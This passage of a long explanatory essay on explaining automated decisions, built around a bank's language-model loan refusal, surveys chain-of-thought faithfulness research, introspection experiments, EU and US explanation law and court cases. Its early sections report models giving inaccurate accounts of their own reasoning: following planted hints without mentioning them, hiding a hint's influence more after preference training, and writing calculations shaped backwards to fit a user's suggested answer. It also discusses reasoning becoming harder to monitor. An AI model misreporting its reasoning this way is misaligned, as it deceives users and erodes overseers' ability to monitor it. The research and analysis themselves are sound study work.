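It also matters whether the bank kept the hidden reasoning or only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer did so in only about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An applicant who sees only the final answer could miss an influence that was explicit in the reasoning just before it.

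A hint test can show that the reasoning left out something that changed the answer. It can't show that reasoning that mentions the hint is otherwise accurate, and it can't detect an influence that nobody thought to plant. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and the same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero, so some answers may have moved to the hinted option by chance. In those cases there was no influence to acknowledge, and the true acknowledgment rates would be somewhat higher.

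### Hints that need working out

The biases Turpin used and the hints Young used give the model an answer, so it can follow them without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues added hints that the model had to work out, and found that Gemini models then rarely followed them without showing it in their written reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tests whether this holds for eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

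Each model received 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. The complex hint was a sum such as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C.

For each model, the researchers counted how often it followed the hint without mentioning it (or, for complex hints, without writing out the sum), then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. This allows for switches to the hinted option by chance, which Young's count includes. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference for GPT-5.5 fell to 5 points, and for most models it was close to zero. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B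 at 17, but it had a different type of complex hint, so its figure isn't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed the complex hints but almost always wrote out the sum.

These results are good news for anyone who relies on written reasoning in hard tasks. But Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't solve the sum without writing it out or because it was less inclined to cheat once it had to do so.

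They also found that a task can require written reasoning from one model and not from another. On hints that involved multiplying long numbers, writing out the steps improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. The task has a shortcut, because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder after dividing by 4. The bank therefore can't rely on a result for another provider's model, or even for its own provider's previous model.

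The models mostly wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to. For every combination of model and hint type, they followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. But nothing forced them to write out their reasoning, so later training could remove the habit.

Dhoot and colleagues saw a change of this kind when they used simple hints to compare successive training stages of the open model OLMo-3. After a stage that taught it to imitate example answers, the model followed the hint on 19% of runs and often admitted it, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trained it on preferred and rejected answers, it followed the hint on 15% of runs. But it hid the hint's influence in 57% of those cases, up from 43%, and tended to argue for the hinted answer instead. The study covered one model family and one set of questions, so other models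 may develop differently.

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model's stated reasoning could become harder to monitor for misbehaviour. This could happen if developers reward reasoning that looks good, train so heavily on final results that the text drifts away from ordinary English, or build models that reason without text. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

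### How Claude explained its addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out the rough size of the sum and its last digit on separate paths. When Anthropic's researchers asked it for the sum in one word, it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

That is how schoolchildren learn to add, and it does give 95, but it is not how the model reached the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. It learned the two skills separately, so there is no particular reason for its explanations to match its calculations.

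Reasoning written before the answer can be misleading too. The researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but the trace showed that it had got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps changed to fit. In an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, Claude got 8 whatever they suggested.

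The model multiplied the 0.8 by 5 to reach its final answer, but the text presented the 0.8 as the result of a calculation that apparently never took place. Similarly, the remark about the applicant's eleven months in the job could have lowered her score and still have been an excuse for a low score that the model was already heading towards.

### Asking about a planted thought

One false report about addition doesn't settle whether models can ever report correctly on what happens inside them. To test this, researchers need to know an internal state in advance, so they plant one. They take a pattern of activity that represents a concept, add it to the model's internal state as it runs, and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. A correct "yes" counts as detection, and naming the concept counts as identification. The researchers also ask when they have planted nothing, to measure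 how often the model gives a false alarm.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published such tests on Claude models in 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had the highest success rates and no false alarms, and that Anthropic's other commercial models had almost no false alarms. Some variants given different final training to minimise refusals often raised false alarms. A model's willingness to say "yes" can evidently change without any change in what it can detect, so a success rate means little on its own.

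*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a replication with Qwen and Llama models. Neither model raised a false alarm in its control runs (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), though 30 runs without one are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Both models detected many of the planted concepts but often named the wrong one, frequently guessing apples. They could apparently detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it.

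Success also depends on the concept. Of the 500 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model detected 242 at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on explaining an earlier output. The researchers planted concepts in the part of a conversation that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had already processed, then questioned the model. It almost always denied that anything had happened, detecting only 0.3% of the injections. Yet its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which faded in the last few layers. When the researchers included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

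The model could also identify, to some extent, which of nine concepts the researchers had planted. They measured this in bits of information, and the document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would score about 3.17 bits.

So a model can sometimes retrieve information about its earlier processing that isn't in the text. But its report depends heavily on how someone asks, and even with the helpful document it missed three in five injections. An injected concept is also an artificial disturbance, and noticing one is much simpler than working out whether a short time in a job or three missed payments lowered a score more.

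### Whether a self-explanation counts

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions, which was open for comment until 26 May. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the draft says that asking a language model to explain itself isn't a valid explanation under European data protection law, because the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. The draft gives the example of a model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9, then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer without describing how the system produced it, and would be equally true if the model had guessed.

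The draft cites a 2024 paper for the claim that language models can't explain themselves, presumably Sarkar's *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Sarkar argues that a model asked to explain an output runs again and predicts text that suits the request. On this account, a true explanation of the mechanism would draw on the weights, the training data or the internal activity that produced the output. If the model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them and is no more credible than the original output. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

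People get hurt by treating a model's statements about its own output as explanations. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing nonexistent cases that ChatGPT had generated. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and the reply was yes.

The argument is weakest at its "if", because within one conversation the model does have access to some of the internal results from its earlier output, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes use them. Sarkar also holds that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference. That is fair for Sarkar's example, "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer.", where the answer would normally come first. The claim doesn't hold for reasoning that the model writes before the answer, especially on a task it can't do without that reasoning, because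 the text is then part of the mechanism that produces the answer.

This reply rebuts the claim that self-explanation is impossible in principle, but it doesn't help the bank much. The applicant wrote eighteen months after the refusal, long after the internal results were gone. Even on the day of the refusal, the bank could not have told a correct report from an invented one without running other tests. On present evidence, the Dutch position is right for a letter to a refused applicant.

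The bank can still use the model's explanation as a suggestion about what to test. If the explanation cites the missed payments, the bank can check it by running the model on a copy of the file with those payments changed. Sarkar also thinks such explanations can usefully prompt people to examine an output critically, if a disclaimer tells them what they are reading.

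## Reasons the affected person can understand and contest

An applicant refused by a bank wants to know why it turned her down and what she can do if it was wrong. A cryptographic fingerprint or a diagram of a network's internal features is of little use to her. Many regulators and consumer lawyers consider the bank's account adequate if she understands the refusal well enough to spot an error and challenge it.

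A short letter can be enough if it gives the real reason. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of three missed payments on a particular card, and she has never had that card, she can object right away without knowing anything about language models.

### Informed self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the moral case in "The Right to Explanation" (2022). She starts from a theory that people have a right when one of their interests is important enough to impose a duty on others. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further those interests. Before a decision, people need to know how an institution decides so that they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know how it decided their case so that they can hold it to account for a mistake or unfair treatment.

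Vredenburgh's argument concerns institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. Someone who dislikes how a restaurant chooses its music can eat elsewhere, but someone who needs a mortgage has to deal with lenders, and switching lenders may not help if several buy the same credit score.

Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have a right to two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation identifies the rules that led from the facts about the applicant to the refusal. A normative explanation gives the intended justification for those rules, such as why the bank treats missed payments as a reason to refuse and why it set the cut-off at 60. She also argues that institutions can provide such explanations without too great a burden.

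The argument fits the bank's cut-off better than the language model. The cut-off is a rule that somebody chose and can defend. Nobody wrote a rule for how many points to deduct for a missed payment, and the bank can only find out how many the model deducts by changing files and rerunning it. The bank might find a pattern regular enough to state as a rule. If it can't, Vredenburgh's argument seems to count against using the model for loans at all.

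An individual right also helps only the people who use it. PPC Land reports that when the Dutch data protection authority surveyed 1,480 residents, nearly two in five didn't know they can ask for a human to step in when an automated system makes a decision about them. Nor can one refusal letter show an applicant that a lender treats women worse than men in general. A regulator who examines thousands of refusals can protect people who never write to the lender. That is a reason to have regulators as well, but the applicant still has an interest in understanding her own refusal.

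### A phone contract for €10 a month

European law already gives the affected person some rights to understand and contest a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts a company's use of solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

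Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding. The EU's highest court largely settled the matter in two cases about credit scores.

In the first, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German credit agency had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, because the lender would owe them one but might not understand the score, and the agency that produced it would have no duty to explain it.

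The second case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had concluded that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK asked how the agency had reached this conclusion. It said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough. The agency provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty, so CK went to court again.

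The second Austrian court noticed that the information CK had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing. The actual assessment was that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The agency apparently hadn't explained the assessment that led to her being refused the contract.

That court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check what the agency disclosed, the expert also wanted a list of scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers.

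The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that CK has a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The main purpose of the right is to let her express her view and contest the decision, so the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The complexity of the agency's system does not excuse it from giving this explanation.

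Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complete trace might satisfy an auditor, but the bank couldn't meet its duty to the applicant just by sending her a copy.

For cases like CK's, the Court suggested a simpler explanation, and the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. It also has the weakness seen in the Finnish loan refusal, since a company can choose to report a change that hides discrimination. The judgment allows national courts to accept such an explanation but doesn't require them to, so a court that suspects a company of doing this can ask for more.

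The ruling requires a company to explain the procedure it "actually" used, so an explanation of a tidier procedure doesn't comply, however clear it is. In CK's case, the Court said that if the real assessment differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency had to explain the difference and how it reached the real result.

The ruling helps CK less in finding out whether an explanation is true. Another part of Article 15 lets her obtain a copy of the data about her so that she can check them. The Court didn't adopt the expert's plan to give her a year of scores for comparison. If a company thinks the information it would have to provide contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. An Austrian law generally ruled out access whenever it would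 compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

This is a sensible way to protect a legitimate secret, but it is slow. CK, whose dispute was over a contract for €10 a month, won her first ruling in October 2019. The court in Luxembourg answered more than five years later, and the case then went back to the court in Vienna.

### Whether an opaque model can comply

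The Dutch authority's draft guidance of April 2026, which rejects a model's explanation of itself, sets out two explanations that companies should provide instead. The general one describes the decision process, the categories of data and the overall weight of the factors. Companies should give it to everyone without being asked, usually before the decision. The specific one covers the decision about one person and is due on request, normally within a month.

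According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the specific explanation should include the personal data that factored into the decision, the weight they carried, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data relate to the outcome. The draft recommends starting with a short overview of the decision, the person's rights and the most relevant data, with the details one click away. In the loan example, the bank would have to disclose the score of 54 as well as the refusal.

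The draft also calls for clear wording, citing an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. One of its bad examples tells an applicant that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The improved version says that the amount she asked to borrow had the most significant impact.

How much a company can explain depends on its model, and the draft arranges models on a range from readable to opaque. A formula for house prices in Groningen is at the readable end. It starts at €100,000 and adds €5,000 per square metre, so anyone can work out that an 80-square-metre home comes to €500,000 and that a larger one would cost more. Large decision trees and formulas with many variables are further along the range, and companies can make them understandable with some effort. Companies can also use techniques such as SHAP or counterfactuals, but the draft cites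 a study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it.

The most opaque models have many inputs, and increasing one input can raise the result in one case and lower it in another. The authority doubts that any technique can yet explain such a model well enough for automated decisions. It therefore wants companies to check, before they start using one, whether they can meet their duty to explain. The bank's language model is almost certainly this opaque, so under the draft's approach the bank might have to stop using it for automatic refusals.

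That looks stricter than the judgment in CK's case. The bank can test how changes to the applicant's file affect the score even though nobody can read the model, and the Court of Justice of the European Union said this kind of information might be enough. Günther and colleagues' proofs partly support the Dutch doubt, but they concern what an explanation reveals about a whole model, and the applicant is contesting only one refusal.

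The text is also provisional. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) reports that the consultation ended on 26 May and that the authority planned to revise the draft based on the responses. In late August, PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) still referred only to the draft.

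### The Uber fine

That August article reported the authority's largest penalty yet for automated decisions, a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, announced on 21 August 2026. Uber's software had monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings, and had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, explains that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human took part in them. They affected the drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money on the platform.

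The authority also found that Uber hadn't adequately informed drivers about how it made these decisions. According to PPC Land, merely notifying a driver of the deactivation doesn't satisfy the duty to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The bank's original letter would also fall short of that duty if it only announced the refusal.

The case offers little guidance on what a good explanation contains. In its summary, the authority doesn't divide the fine between the two findings, and it objected mainly to the lack of human involvement. So a driver could have received a flawless explanation of the rating threshold and still have lost the account unlawfully.

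Uber is contesting the decision. A spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also said in its defense that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The authority hasn't published a total for all the automated suspensions.

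The law could change while the appeal is pending. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make decisions automatically. The proposal would let a company automate a decision even where a human could have made it.

### The AI Act's right and its missing logs

A bank could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a loan officer approve every refusal. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some such decisions, because it applies to any decision an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person is involved. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

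Article 86, the European Union's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to explain the system's role in the decision and set out the decision's "main elements". It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

In the loan example, the bank is the deployer. Mahale points out that the language model's supplier owes the applicant nothing under this article, even though it knows the most about the model. To explain the system's role, the bank would have to say that the model's score alone determined the refusal. If a loan officer had been involved, the bank would have to say what the officer did with the score.

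Mahale thinks that neither part of the duty covers how the system produced its output. This is convincing when a person weighs the score alongside other factors, because that person's reasons are then the main elements of the decision. It is less convincing for this bank, where the score alone determines the decision. If the bank can't mention the missed payments, it has hardly any elements left to explain. No court has yet had to choose between these readings.

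Mahale also sees a gap in the timetable. The right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duty to keep logs that could support one doesn't begin until 2 December 2027. The dates follow from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July.

| Article | What it provides | Applies to credit scoring from |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | The deployer must explain a decision on request | 2 August 2026 |
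| 6(2) | The uses listed in Annex III count as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer must do the same | 2 December 2027 |

Mahale's dates are correct. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the logging rules, and left Article 86 with the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it is doubtful that applicants can use the Article 86 right yet.

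One reason, shown in the table, is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk is among those postponed to December 2027. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk before then.

The other reason is the amended Article 111(2). It exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the relevant rules of Chapter III begin to apply, unless someone significantly changes the system's design after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the exemption refers to the whole regulation, apart from its outright prohibitions. Taken literally, the exemption would free the bank from Article 86 as long as the design of its present system stays essentially unchanged.

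An applicant's lawyer could answer that the legislators intended a narrower exemption. According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption is meant to give providers more time and to spare them extra requirements and certification for an existing design. The preamble doesn't mention removing a right that individuals hold against deployers. This argument is respectable, but it would have to overcome the wording of the article. Mahale is right that nobody has to keep logs under the Act before December 2027, but probably overstates how firmly the right to an explanation is already in force.

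Even after that date, logs might not help someone who waits eighteen months, because a company only has to keep them for six. It may keep them longer, and banks will have to handle them under the record-keeping rules for financial services. The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so, as Mahale observes, the general description of a system can be kept twenty times as long as the log of an individual decision. The Act also prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for credit scoring.

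An applicant whose refusal is fully automatic would do better to rely on the GDPR, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and the GDPR has no similar delay. From 20 November 2026, the EU's revised consumer credit directive will also give borrowers a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment. According to a Dutch document on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site, after *SCHUFA* this right largely duplicates the GDPR's in slightly different words, which could cause confusion.

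### Credit refusals in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days.

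The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and it must disclose every principal reason, even one that sounds odd, such as the age of her car.

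The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted. The notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The lender also doesn't have to tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

The commentary suggests choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest behind are the principal reasons. The two comparisons can produce different lists because they use different baselines, which also affect SHAP shares. Both comparisons assume that the system awards points for each factor separately. The bank's language model doesn't, so the bank would need another method that gives substantially similar results.

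In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In a 2023 circular, it said that a lender can't just pick the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't an adequate reason.

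These circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw when its leadership changes. The duty to give specific reasons is in Regulation B itself, which has no exception for complicated models. A bank that can't find out why its model refused someone would have trouble meeting that duty even if the circulars were withdrawn.

Some states are adding duties that resemble the European ones. From 1 January 2027, California's rules on automated decision-making technology will let people ask a business for information about the logic behind a significant decision, such as a lending decision, and how the business used the output. But California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a bank holds about a loan applicant. Colorado, under SB 26-189, and Connecticut are also due to add duties concerning individual automated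 decisions in 2027.

### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose the bank kept the file and the model, and has rerun the application to find out what mattered. With the original file, 20 of 100 runs reached the cut-off of 60. Without the missed payments, 91 did. With the payments left in and ten years in the job instead of eleven months, 23 did. Under the GDPR, the bank could write something like this:

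> Our software refused your loan application without any employee taking part in the decision. The software obtained your credit file from the credit bureau named below. A language model read the file and your application and scored the application 54 out of 100. We refuse every application that scores below 60. The three missed card payments in your credit file made the most difference. The enclosed copy of the file shows the card and the dates. The model's scores vary, so we scored your application 100 times with these payments and 100 times without them. It scored 60 or more in 20 runs with the payments and in 91 without them. The assessment we produced at the time named your eleven months in your present job as the main concern, but in our tests this made little difference. Please tell us if any of the enclosed data are wrong or belong to someone else. You have the right to have an employee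 review this decision, to give us your point of view and to contest the refusal. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

The figures replace the vague words that the Amsterdam court disliked. The bank can't truthfully say that she would have got the loan without the missed payments, because nine runs in 100 still fell short. "You might have been approved" would be accurate but nearly useless. Giving the counts is exact and honest, though some readers will find them harder to follow than a plain reason.

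The letter also corrects the assessment, because the applicant may already have seen it and needs to know which of the two accounts to contest. A bank would be tempted to leave the correction out, since including it means admitting that the system's written reasons were misleading.

The American notice would be much shorter:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reason is delinquent past or present credit obligations with others. We used information from the credit bureau named below, which did not make this decision and cannot tell you why we made it. You may get a free copy of your credit report from the bureau if you ask within 60 days, and you may dispute any inaccurate or incomplete information with the bureau.

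The bank would add its own name and address, the bureau's contact details and a standard paragraph about discrimination in lending. If it had used a credit score from the bureau, it would have to disclose that too. The second paragraph comes from a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

"Length of employment" is also on the regulator's sample list of reasons, and a careless bank would choose it. Software could easily take the main concern from the model's assessment and tick the matching box. The notice would look normal but break the rule that a lender must disclose its actual reasons.

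The American notice omits the language model, the score of 54 and the size of the effect, but it might help this applicant sooner. If the missed payments belong to another woman with the same name, the notice gives her the right reason within weeks and directs her to the bureau that mixed up the files. In Europe, she would get the fuller letter only after asking for it, and she didn't write to the bank until eighteen months later.

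By then she would have missed the American 60-day limit for requesting reasons. But Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and any statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant of a consumer credit decision. The American bank should still have her file. A European bank that kept its AI logs only for the AI Act's minimum period could have deleted them a year earlier, unless another law required it to keep them.

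## Grounds a court can check

An applicant who doesn't believe the bank's letter can go to court or complain to a regulator. The court or regulator then has to decide whether the refusal was lawful and whether the bank used the right facts and followed its own rules. On this view, the bank owes its account to them, and the account is adequate if they can check all of this, even if the applicant would find it unreadable.

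The view comes from the courts that supervise public bodies. These courts can't inspect an official's thoughts, so they examine how the official made the decision.

### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, turned this practice into a framework for software. They call a decision process reviewable if the organisation running it keeps the records an outsider needs to assess it. Their model is English administrative law. When someone challenges a council's decision, an English court asks whether the official with the power to decide really made the decision, considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right and avoided even the appearance of bias. It generally doesn't ask whether the council reached the right result. The council has no general duty to give reasons, although failing to give them for a serious decision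 can be unlawful.

Much of what a court would ask about happens before the software receives its first application or after it produces a result, so Cobbe and colleagues want records from four stages. The last column applies them to the loan.

| Stage | Steps | What the bank might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying the system | Why the bank wanted software to refuse loans, and what the supplier promised |
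| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Results of trying the model on past applications |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The credit file, the assessment, the score, the letter and any report to the credit bureau |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier complaints about mixed-up files, and what the bank did about them |

Suppose the bank bought its system to help loan officers sort applications, and a manager later let it reject applications by itself to save on staff. A trace of one application wouldn't show this change, but a judge would want to know who approved it and whether anyone tested the system first.

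Cobbe and colleagues think organisations sometimes fail to keep such records because nobody realises they will matter. But they don't want organisations to record everything, because that can overwhelm reviewers and reduce applicants' privacy. A record should be accurate, relevant and comprehensible to the person who will check it, and no more detailed than the check requires. It should also cover what people actually did, because daily practice often departs from the manual.

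They argue that a reviewer can often assess a decision without an explanation of the model. To check whether irrelevant information affected the decision, for example, the reviewer can look at the factors the designers selected, the training data and the input data. This works well for a scoring formula with a dozen inputs, but less well for the bank's language model, because nobody selected its factors. The model receives the whole credit file and could give weight to anything in it, including the applicant's name.

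Cobbe and colleagues also offer their framework to private companies, but they don't claim that the legal standards for councils bind banks. To challenge the refusal, the applicant would need a law that covers lenders, such as one on discrimination or data protection. Most of the leading judgments concern public bodies, so they apply to her case only by analogy.

### Teachers who couldn't check their scores

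The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), considered a system that rated teachers in Houston. The software company SAS compared the growth in each teacher's pupils' test scores with the average for Texas. SAS divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and any teacher who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. The school district wanted at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave, but between 20% and 25% did in each of three school years.

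The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils who counted towards their score. It couldn't give them the equations or the program code, which SAS kept secret even from the district. Teachers also couldn't see all the test scores behind the comparison. The district admitted that it never checked the ratings and that no teacher could reproduce one. The union's expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but couldn't reproduce the ratings either.

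Earlier rulings require a public school to tell a teacher facing dismissal the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. The Texas court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over traces of cocaine in their urine. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but the samples no longer existed when they wanted to test them. The appeal court held that they were entitled to run their own test. The Texas court agreed that the teachers had a similar right to test their scores.

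The district had also told teachers that it couldn't correct one score alone, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and everyone else's score might change. The court concluded that a teacher couldn't verify her own score without the data behind all the others. The district argued that nobody has a right to reproduce a score to the last decimal place, but the decimals could matter because a teacher at −2.01 and one at −1.99 received different ratings.

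The court let SAS keep its trade secrets. It said that if a public body can't fairly dismiss people on the basis of a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

The court let only the teachers' claim about fair procedure go to trial. It rejected their other claims, including that the scores measured teaching too badly to be a rational basis for dismissal. The constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", so the teachers were entitled to check the arithmetic but not to have a better measure. The parties settled in October 2017. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, while the national teachers' union AFT said only that the district had agreed to restrict its use.

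### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentence

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a year before the Houston ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a score whose calculation was secret. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Loomis was rated a high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge cited the scores anyway when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

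Loomis could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about him, such as how many times the police had arrested him. He couldn't see how COMPAS weighed the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated that as a trade secret. His expert witness pointed out that the judge didn't know whether the program compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought Loomis had enough to protect that right, since he could correct the answers, argue that the scores were wrong and read the same report as the judge. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from letting them determine whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also state other factors that independently support the sentence.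 Every report with COMPAS scores must include a warning to the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest they may rate minority offenders too high, that nobody has validated the program for Wisconsin, and that its developer didn't design it for sentencing.

The two courts reached different results largely because they differed on how much the score mattered. In Houston, a teacher could lose her job because of a low score. The Wisconsin court found that the judge had given the COMPAS scores "little or no weight". The bank's score alone determines the outcome, so the loan applicant's case is closer to the teachers'.

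Checking the answers entered into a program also doesn't show whether its calculation is sound. The program could have the right number of arrests and still give them an absurd weight. Because COMPAS's calculation was secret, the two sides in *Loomis* couldn't agree on how it used sex. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared men only with other men. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, without establishing which side was right.

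In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson objected to the court's refusal to let Northpointe submit a brief. She also wanted sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses openly, which would give appeals courts "a meaningful record to review".

### Assumptions behind a correct calculation

In May 2017, the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on permits for activities that release nitrogen near protected nature areas. A farmer who wanted to expand, for example, entered the plans in a program called AERIUS, which calculated how much nitrogen would land on each hectare of sensitive habitat and checked whether that fitted within the amount the government had set aside. If the amount fitted, the authorities could grant the permit by referring to a single national assessment.

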